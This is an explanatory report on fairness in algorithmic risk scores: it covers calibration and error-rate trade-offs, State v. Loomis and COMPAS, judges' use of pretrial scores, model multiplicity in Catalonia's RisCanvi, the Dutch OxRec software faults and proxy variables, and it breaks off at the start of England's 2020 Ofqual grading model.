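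In a 2025 reply, Hu disputes that calibration gives a score one meaning. Unless a score is perfectly accurate, it may be calibrated for Black and white people but not for men and women, or for other groupings of the same people. COMPAS is an example, since its high scores overstated women's risk relative to men's. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether calibration should be required at all, arguing that people do not usually consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

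A lender can also discriminate using calibrated scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Calibration is therefore at best a minimum requirement, and an auditor also has to check what information the designers left out.

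### Why error rates can mislead

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both measures as definitions of fairness. They argue that decision makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. If detaining a person does harm $c$ and preventing a violent crime has benefit $b$, detention is worthwhile when the risk exceeds $c/b$. Someone who would accept four detentions to prevent one violent crime should therefore detain people whose risk is above 25%.

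Under such a rule, error rates depend heavily on how risk is distributed in each group. A group with more people above 25% will usually have a higher false positive rate, even though everyone faces the same threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates average over everyone above or below the threshold, while discrimination depends on where the threshold is set.

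A court could keep one calibrated score and equalise error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, a remedy that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated that, for violent re-arrest in Broward, equalising false positive rates with the least overall harm would require moving the threshold from 25% to 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their 2018 text swaps these two figures, as its discussion of who is harmed makes clear.) The court would jail white defendants with a 20% risk, although detaining them would do more harm than it prevents. It would release Black defendants with a 28% risk, and their own communities would suffer much of the resulting harm, since most violent crime happens between people who know each other.

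A court could also equalise the false positive rates by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them their average score. The rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The court would then detain Black defendants largely by chance, rather than because they were the riskiest.

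Heavier policing can also lower the false positive rate. Suppose police in Broward had arrested 500 more Black people for minor drug offences, all of whom scored low and did not reoffend. The same 805 people would still have been wrongly flagged, but the false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 35%.

The same problem arises when being flagged benefits a person. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) studied screening for diabetes, which they assume is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. Screening at that threshold misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both miss rates 0.7%, but doctors would then test some white patients whose risk is too low to justify screening and pass over some Asian patients whose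 risk is high enough.

These are good reasons not to make equal error rates a design rule. But the argument for a single threshold assumes that an error does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detention may do more damage in Black communities and that this could justify different thresholds. Their argument also depends on accurate estimates of risk, which arrest records may not provide.

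### Base rates as products of policing

Both impossibility results take the base rates as given. In Broward these are arrest rates, which unequal policing can distort. Suppose police detected every Black reoffender but only just over three-quarters of the white ones. Both groups would then have a true reoffending rate of 51%, and neither result would force a choice between the measures.

If the undetected white reoffenders had the same mix of scores as the detected ones, COMPAS would fail by Northpointe's standard as well as ProPublica's. Its flag would be correct for 77% of flagged white defendants and 63% of flagged Black defendants, and the false positive rates would be 16% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants.

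Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that this problem has no easy solution. Counting only arrests for violence doesn't close the gap in base rates, since 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants in their Broward data had a new arrest for a violent offence. They add that real differences in reoffending result partly from past discrimination, but they consider it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for recording those differences accurately.

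Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, instead proposes moving from "formal" fairness, which compares statistics at a single decision, to "substantive" fairness, which also considers the inequalities behind the data and what the decision does to people. On this view, a county that cannot make its detention scores fair should ask whether a high score has to lead to detention. The theorem still holds, so the fairness measures would still conflict, but the conflict can matter less.

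### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that any particular disparity is justified. If a programmer secretly added two points to every Black defendant's score, the error rates would still satisfy Chouldechova's identity. A vendor who cites the theorem has explained why *some* gap must exist but still has to account for its size. The theorem also doesn't rank the fairness measures or imply that they all fail equally badly.

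Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, deal with the question of size. For a score that is calibrated in the population as a whole, they prove that

$$\text{miscalibration} + \text{error imbalance} = \text{MSE}\times\big(P(G\mid Y{=}1)-P(G\mid Y{=}0)\big).$$

The two terms on the left are weighted averages of the differences between the groups. The right-hand side is what they call the total unfairness budget. In it, MSE is the mean squared error of the score, and the bracket is group $G$'s share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Applied to the flags for Black and white defendants in ProPublica's table, the formula gives 0.226 × (0.663 − 0.547), or about 0.026. Error imbalance accounts for 56% of this and miscalibration for 44%, so COMPAS did not fully meet Northpointe's standard either.

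Better prediction therefore reduces total unfairness, while a fairness adjustment that makes a score less accurate increases it. Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data. Models with more variables had less total unfairness, and standard fairness methods tended to reduce one kind while increasing another. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the formula, so some people may still have a complaint when the total is small. The conflict can also disappear when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example in which a score passes every test despite unequal averages.

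Removing group information from the inputs does not resolve the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ between groups, removing all group information, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves nothing that helps to predict the outcome.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question whether base rates have to stay fixed, since people may change their behaviour when they know how an institution will classify them and what will follow. In their model, the institution first equalises error rates by adding some randomness to its decisions. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both groups behave alike, which makes the base rates equal, so predictive parity holds as well. The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. Fines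 that rise with income are one precedent, but in a criminal court this could mean a harsher penalty for one of two defendants with the same flag, because of that defendant's group.

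## State v. Loomis: what a defendant may know, and what judges do with scores

In July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its analysis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) whether a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing. The case was about one man's right to due process, not error rates across groups. The justices had to decide how much a defendant may find out about a score and how far it may affect his sentence.

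### The charges and the score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

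The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three risk scales: pretrial, general and violent recidivism. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether a person goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences added up to eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

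### Secrecy, group data and gender

Loomis relied on earlier rulings that defendants must be able to see and answer the information a sentencing judge uses. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how the score weighed the facts about him. The court replied that he had seen everything the judge had seen. His COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, including his number of previous arrests (12), and he could dispute any of them or argue that other facts made the score wrong.

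This protects a defendant against false inputs but not against a bad formula or faulty software. A patient who checked only the records behind a faulty QRISK2 score would have found nothing wrong. Wisconsin also had not tested COMPAS on its own population. The justices noted mixed evidence from California. A 2007 report found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found the general recidivism scale acceptable but not the violence scale.

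Loomis also argued that a score based on other people's behaviour violated his right to an individualised sentence. The justices agreed that this would raise a due-process problem if the score decided the case, but saw no violation when it was one factor among several. The same objection applies to a judge who treats a long criminal record as a sign of danger, since that judge is also generalising from other people.

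His last argument concerned gender. Because COMPAS's method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis thought the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it ranked each person against others of the same sex. The court held that either use was acceptable if it made the scores more accurate. The Broward data support the point about accuracy, since high scores there overstated women's risk. But Loomis did not bring a claim under the Constitution's equal protection clause, and accuracy might not have defeated one. In 1976 the US Supreme Court used that clause to strike down a state's different drinking ages for men and women, although the state had statistics to support them.

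### What the court allowed

The justices unanimously upheld the sentence. They said judges may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision, and set the conditions of that supervision. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment has to list these limits and give five warnings:

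- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
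- Its developers meant it for corrections staff who decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to reconcile with the permitted uses, because if low scores can help keep some offenders out of prison, high scores can help send others there. Loomis's judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. He later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But any judge can say so afterwards, and an appeal court has little means of checking. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but that distinction is just as hard to check in practice.

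### Arguments over the warnings

A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings would do little to make judges more sceptical. The warnings mention criticisms of COMPAS without indicating how serious these are, and many judges lack the training to assess that themselves. Judges may also feel pressure to use whatever tool the state supplies. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, concluded that the court had failed to protect defendants' due-process rights.

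Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any tool they consider. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing to accept a brief from Northpointe, although neither side's lawyers could answer most of the court's questions about COMPAS. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Openness alone would not solve the problem for most defendants, because even an open-source tool takes money and technical skill to audit, as Ugwudike (2025) points out in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*.

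The ruling is easier to defend when compared with sentencing without scores. The justices observed that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's usual practice. Defendants cannot see exactly how a judge weighs each factor either, and researchers can at least test a score on thousands of cases. This is a good argument for using statistical tools, but not for keeping them secret, since simple published formulas did about as well in Broward.

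The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, so the ruling does not bind courts outside Wisconsin. That month the Kansas Court of Appeals held in *State v. Walls* that a defendant was entitled to see his full assessment on another tool, the LSI-R, not just a summary. The Kansas ruling is consistent with *Loomis* because it protects access to the answers and does not address the formula. In 2018 the Iowa Supreme Court did not decide the due-process question in *State v. Gordon* because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing.

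Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case brought by an Indigenous prisoner. It held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to use accurate information, because it had relied on the tools for years without checking whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. It did not find that the scores were wrong. Ugwudike describes the court as agreeing that the tools ignored relevant cultural factors, which is broader than what it held. The ruling makes the institution responsible for validation, whereas in Wisconsin the judge receives a warning that validation is missing.

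### How judges respond to scores

The Wisconsin justices trusted judges to give scores limited weight. Research on bail and sentencing shows that judges often depart from the scores, but that some defendants benefit from this more than others.

Kentucky has the best-studied reform. From June 2011 a state law, HB 463, required judges to consider a pretrial risk score and recommended release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation if they gave a reason, as *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* explains. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), a study of more than a million cases by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. According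 to The Intercept (2020), more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by early 2016, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

The economist Alex Albright reported in 2019 that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. But her study found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention after adjusting for regional trends. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Albright compared people with similar scores, while Stevenson measured the law's overall effect on detention. If Albright is right, judges could treat defendants unequally even if the score itself were perfectly fair.

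Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), separates the effect of the score from the effect of the recommendation. Kentucky judges could already see risk levels before June 2011, when the new law added a recommendation of leniency in low-risk and moderate-risk cases but not in high-risk ones. Albright compared the two groups and found that decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Some of this rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores, although judges seem to have used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

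Her explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this, but judges may also have followed the recommendations because they came from the legislature. Either way, a warning that a score is only one factor may matter less than whether the score comes with a recommendation.

Virginia gives judges a risk score for certain drug and property offenders, originally to divert the lowest-risk 25% of those bound for prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Virginia and Kentucky as case studies of how judges use such tools. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), they found that higher scores led to longer sentences in Virginia and lower scores to shorter ones. But they found no robust evidence of less reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were also systematically more lenient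 to young defendants than the scores suggested. Judges who depart from the score are not always misjudging the risk, because although youth raises the predicted risk, judges have long treated it as a reason for a milder sentence, considering young people less to blame.

Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) cites a court finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial service's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. In England and Wales, Ugwudike reports that when probation officers proposed immediate custody in 2022, courts imposed it in 89% of cases. This is weak evidence that scores drive sentences, because officers also use their own judgement and courts see many of the same facts. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in eight US jurisdictions and found that pretrial officers can also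 override the tools before a case reaches the judge. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that bail hearings last two to five minutes, which leaves judges little time to question a score.

### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked how much bail decisions could improve if judges followed a good model. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict who would miss a court date, the main risk that New York law told judges to consider.

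The researchers partly avoided the selective-labels problem, the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, by comparing judges who see similar cases but release different shares of defendants. They began with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They then used the model to select which of them would be jailed, until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. The remaining defendants missed court less often than those the stricter judges had released.

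In a citywide simulation, the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. The gains were nearly as large when the researchers required the model not to increase racial disparities in detention.

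These figures assume that the model makes the decision. In Kentucky, where judges kept the final say, the actual gains were small. The simulation also scores judges on a single outcome, so if they released some risky defendants for other reasons, as Virginia's judges did with young people, those releases count as errors.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if Northpointe had published its formula, Loomis could not have known whether another formula, just as accurate, would have rated him lower. Two models can each be right about 65% of people but wrong about different people. In the extreme case their errors never overlap and they disagree about 70% of people. For a large set of models with the same error rate $e$, the average agreement between pairs can fall to about

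$$1-2e(1-e),$$

which is just under 55% when $e$ is 35%. The more the models' errors fall on the same people, the more they agree.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), presented at a conference on AI and ethics, measured this disagreement for RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. The study covers 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019 and counts reoffending as a return to prison for a new crime within five years. This avoids using arrests as a proxy but still misses undetected crime.

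The researchers built 78 simple points-based models that had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. They also designed the models so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time on 1,881 people released in 2019, although they weighted the same facts quite differently. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. For the rest, mostly people close to the threshold, the label depended on which model the prison chose. Disagreement may be worse elsewhere. Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies often found a lot of it in benchmark data, including the COMPAS file.

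They propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In idw's *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (2026), Singh says it would be hard to justify a higher score that arose only because one of several equally good models happened to be chosen. The policy works like an automatic appeal, so prisoners would not have to find and argue for the more favourable model.

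| Tested on 2019 releases | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 5% | 84% |
| A single new model (average of ten) | 43% | 17% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 28% | 31% |

Compared with a typical single model, the lowest-score policy, which resolves doubt in the prisoner's favour, would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people in the test group and missed about 77 more who returned to prison. RisCanvi, the current tool, misses most people who return to prison but wrongly flags very few. Replacing it with the new system would produce over five times as many false positives, even under the lowest-score policy.

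The policy may have succeeded partly because taking the lowest score corrects for the models' tendency to overestimate risk. They tended to overestimate it because about 55% of the people in the training data had returned to prison, compared with 29% of the test group. A higher threshold might have had some of the same effect. The policy also becomes more lenient as analysts add models, and the principle of favouring the defendant does not determine how many to include.

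The proposal would not stop people from misusing the score after a prison issues it. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors in Catalonia opposed prisoners' release by quoting high RisCanvi scores, even though prison staff had already lowered those scores and explained why.

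## OxRec in Dutch probation: wrong formulas and proxies for origin

The Dutch probation service used OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism), a tool with a published formula, but the service's software calculated the risk wrongly for about seven years. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could not check how COMPAS had calculated his score because its maker kept the formula secret. The Justice and Security Inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms") made the OxRec errors public in February 2026.

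### How OxRec works

Researchers at Oxford University built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. For the Dutch version, a probation officer answers 13 questions about a person's sex, age, length of detention, current and earlier violent offences, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol and drug misuse, and mental health.

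Each answer adds a weight to a sum, $s$, or subtracts one. The weights come from a Cox regression, a method for modelling how soon an event happens. In its general form, the probability of reoffending within a given period is

$$p = 1 - S_0^{\,e^{s}},$$

where $S_0$ is the share of people with $s=0$ who have not reoffended by the end of the period. In the model for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to the sum, which multiplies the rate of reoffending by $e^{0.4117}$, or about 1.5. Being a woman subtracts 1.364, which cuts the rate by about three-quarters.

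The officer sees four percentages: the risk of any new offence and of a violent one, each within one year and within two. The software also assigns a category. For any new offence within two years, a risk below 30% is low and a risk of 50% or more is high. For violence the cut-offs are 10% and 30%.

The three Dutch probation organisations have used OxRec since 2018, recently about 44,000 times a year. OxRec was a compulsory part of every advisory report on a suspect or convicted person. Prosecutors and judges use these reports when considering sentences, conditions of supervision and early release.

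### Three faults in the software

OxRec has one formula for people in detention and another for people who are not. The probation service's software had swapped them, so its risk scores were too low for detained people and too high for the others.

The software also wrongly treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained, which partly hid the first fault. Because of the swap, these people got the formula for detainees, which was the right one. Repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

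The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending. The code used 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. In a Cox model, this difference lowers a drug user's estimated risk by at most about two percentage points, which can change the risk category only for people near a cut-off.

The Inspectorate found all three faults by examining the program code, its version history and the design documents, and concluded that the faults had existed since 2018. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, replied in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the errors arose in the local software and that the original developers did not work on it.

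### Swedish weights and Dutch clients

OxRec also had problems that correct code would not have fixed. Before the launch, the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden, and the formula greatly overestimated the risk. The developers therefore multiplied everyone's probability by a constant so that the average matched the observed reoffending rate. This could not improve the AUC, because it did not change who ranked above whom.

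Fazel rejects the criticism that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, arguing that the developers adapted it for the Netherlands. They did adjust the overall level of risk to Dutch data, but the weight of each answer relative to the others still came from the Swedish data.

The answers also meant different things in the two countries. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children as employment. The Inspectorate found changed definitions for 11 of the 13 variables. The validation researchers suggested that such changes may have contributed to the weaker performance.

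Two of the original variables were missing. The service left out migration background because using it would have treated people differently by ethnicity, which Article 1 of the Dutch constitution forbids. It gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had one, and did not refit the model. The other missing variable was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch validation data did not include it, so the software assumed that nobody had it, and officers could not enter it. People with psychosis therefore got scores that were too low. Fazel points out that a general question about mental illness remained, and that at most 3% of people in comparable samples have a severe condition.

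The Inspectorate wanted the service to refit the model, since removing one variable affects the best weights for the others. Refitting makes sense for accuracy but could make discrimination worse. The Swedish weights for neighbourhood and income come from a model that also included migration background, so they estimate how much neighbourhood and income matter among people of similar origin. If analysts refit the model without origin, these two variables can absorb part of its effect and become stronger proxies for it. Analysts can avoid this by including origin when they fit the weights and then giving everyone the same value for it, which is roughly what the service did.

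### What the 21% figure measures

To estimate the combined effect of the software faults and the missing variables, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million. It calculated each score twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did.

| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
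| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Share of probabilities too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

In the simulation, about 21% of the combinations ended up in the wrong category for general reoffending. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), describes this as an incorrect assessment in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The simulation does not support that wording, because it gives every possible combination the same weight, regardless of how often officers see it in actual clients.

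This could make a large difference, because if severe mental illness is a yes-or-no variable, half of all combinations include it, compared with Fazel's figure of 3% for real people. The direction of the errors is also uncertain. The swap lowered scores for detained people and raised them for others, so whether OxRec usually underestimated risk depends on how many clients were in detention.

The benchmark is also debatable because the intended version of OxRec uses migration background. Some of the 21% therefore reflects differences from a version that the service had good legal reasons not to use. All these figures compare the software only with the formula it was supposed to run, so they do not measure how often OxRec was wrong about who reoffended.

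Fazel ran his own simulation of 100,000 people and told NL Times that the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%. This may be compatible with the Inspectorate's results. If overestimates and underestimates are allowed to cancel out, the Inspectorate's figures show that predictions of general reoffending were about two points too low on average. The average error regardless of direction was about five points for general reoffending and about one point for violent reoffending. Fazel's figure is reassuring about the average client but less so about individuals, because the largest errors in the Inspectorate's simulation exceeded 15 points.

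The probation service could find out how many real clients got the wrong category by running the same answers through the correct formula, although data on severe mental illness would still be missing. According to the Inspectorate, the service has collected data since 2018 that it could have used to refit the model.

### Why publication was not enough

Anyone could read OxRec's weights and formulas in a journal, and the resulting percentages appeared in the reports that went to court. The Inspectorate found 97 published Dutch judgments that referred to OxRec. A defence lawyer with a client's 13 answers could in principle have recalculated the score and noticed that it was wrong, but there is no sign that anyone did.

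Publishing a formula lets outsiders examine it, but does not show whether the software uses it. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor at Maastricht, studied the research behind OxRec in 2020 and raised serious objections to it. He could not have discovered from the papers that the software had swapped the formulas, because the papers gave them correctly. A fault in the program for the QRISK2 heart-risk score went undetected for years for much the same reason.

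Programmers could have caught the Dutch errors before the launch by entering invented clients and comparing the results with a separate calculation from the published formula. The software's probabilities were always at least slightly off, so even a small test with exact figures would have revealed a problem. The Inspectorate found that the service's software tests were inadequate and that no one person or body was responsible for maintaining its risk tools.

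Publication did not help the officers who used the scores either, because their screens did not show the weights. They could not tell which answers had produced a high result. The service's tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences do show the points for each answer.

### How much officers relied on the score

The service describes OxRec as a "mirror" for an officer's own judgement. Officers may depart from the score if they give reasons, but their training made this harder. One internal podcast described their own judgement as about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who expected a medium risk might reconsider if OxRec gave a low score, depending on how far the score was from the cut-off.

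In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. Officers had many of the same facts in front of them, so the match does not show that they copied the score. But they saw the score immediately before entering their final judgement, which could have influenced them to agree with it. Five officers partly confirmed this in interviews with the Inspectorate. Some gave the score as much weight as their own assessment, and some said it could be decisive in doubtful cases. A 2021 university study found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on officers' judgements of general risk, though it did not describe OxRec as decisive.

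The Inspectorate did not study how the errors affected probation advice, or what prosecutors and judges did with that advice. Jessica Westerik, director of the largest probation organisation, could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

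### Neighbourhood and income

Removing migration background from OxRec did not remove all information about it. Van Dijck warned in 2020 that many people with a migration background live in particular neighbourhoods, so the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. He says in Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* that nobody knew whether the tool profiled people by ethnicity, and that it would be better to stop using it for the time being.

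The service concluded that there was no discrimination. In a reply written with Fazel, its staff argued that OxRec contained no questions about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the probabilities by only 0–2% on average. The minister responsible told parliament that the score distinguished people by socio-economic status, not by race or origin. Neither answer deals with Van Dijck's point, because a variable that measures socio-economic status can still put people of one origin at a disadvantage, even when nobody is asked about ethnicity, as at the student-finance agency DUO.

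In its standards for risk profiling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use such variables only if they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative is available, and the benefits outweigh the harm to individuals and society. The organisation must also keep monitoring quality.

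The Inspectorate concluded that the service had not met these conditions and that its use of the two variables was therefore prohibited. The service had never compared OxRec with a version without them. The neighbourhood score can also hardly improve the predictions substantially if, as the service argued in its defence, it barely changes the result. Such a small effect limits the harm the score can do, but nobody has reported how much income changes the result.

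Westerik told Dutch television that the service had taken the 2020 warning "very seriously", but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to consider neighbourhood and income relevant. Evidence that a variable predicts reoffending only partly justifies using it. The insurer Dazure could defend its use of postcodes partly because no equally practical alternative avoided the effect, but the probation service had not looked for such an alternative.

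There is still no evidence of how OxRec's scores or errors differed by origin. The Inspectorate showed that the service had not justified using two risky variables or checked their effects. It did not measure a disparity like the one ProPublica found in Broward County.

### The pause and the government's answers

The Inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They repaired the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. State Secretary Van Bruggen defended the delay in written answers to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). Van Bruggen argued that stopping OxRec changed the daily work of many officers and that the service needed time to agree on new procedures.

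During the pause, officers still estimate the risk of reoffending, using a structured questionnaire and checks by colleagues. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) explains that the aim is to bring OxRec back after improvements. The service promised to verify the whole program first. The ministry's letter confirms that the swap was repaired but does not state whether the service also repaired the short-detention fault, which causes errors only once the swap is gone.

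The service did not pause its three tools for sexual offences. The Inspectorate had found no errors in their software, but two of them, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, have no known validation on Dutch offenders.

In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), state secretary Van Bruggen agreed that ignoring factors such as neighbourhood and income could make predictions less realistic, and said that the probation service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions. Van Bruggen also knew of no case in which an algorithm had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavier punishment. This is weak reassurance, because the ministry also says that nobody can reconstruct whether officers would have given different advice without the errors.

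The probation service's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 16 February 2026, lists the tool as "in development" and reports that a new Dutch validation is under way. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

### OASys in England and Wales

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which combines an officer's structured assessment with statistical predictions of reoffending. Here the government did examine accuracy by ethnicity, and its 2015 research compendium on OASys reported that the predictions ranked white offenders by risk more accurately than Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders. Less accurate ranking makes a score less informative about individuals in those groups, but it does not mean that their scores were too high.

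Prisoners have complained that their OASys records contain false entries which they cannot get corrected. Publishing the formula or fixing the software would not correct such entries. The Wisconsin court's main answer to Loomis was that he could dispute the facts behind his score, but that safeguard gives little protection if staff leave a disputed entry in place. An uncorrected entry can also affect later assessments if officers copy it from one report to the next.

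The Ministry of Justice planned to begin replacing OASys in 2026 with a system called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths. This will not resolve the prisoners' complaint if the old entries move into the new system unchecked.

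## England's 2020 exam grades: the Ofqual standardisation model

In August 2020 about 275,000 students in England received A-level grades for exams that had never taken place. A-levels are subject exams that students usually take at 18, often in three subjects, and university offers commonly depend on the results. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. The exam boards had calculated the 2020 grades with a statistical model designed by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Ofqual abandoned the model four days after students received their grades. The model did what its designers intended, so the dispute was about the design, whereas part of the trouble with OxRec was software that ran the wrong formula.

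### What ministers asked for and what teachers sent

Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled the summer exams on 18 March because of the pandemic. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the regulator would have preferred socially distanced exams or, failing that, a delay. Two days before the cancellation, Ofqual had warned ministers that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for all students would be "challenging, if not impossible". On 31 March Williamson formally directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the spread of grades was similar to earlier years. A sudden rise in grades would have disadvantaged students from other years who were competing for the same places and jobs.

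For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and a rank order of the students at each grade. According to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), those grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Between 2018 and 2019, the share at A or above had changed by about one percentage point.

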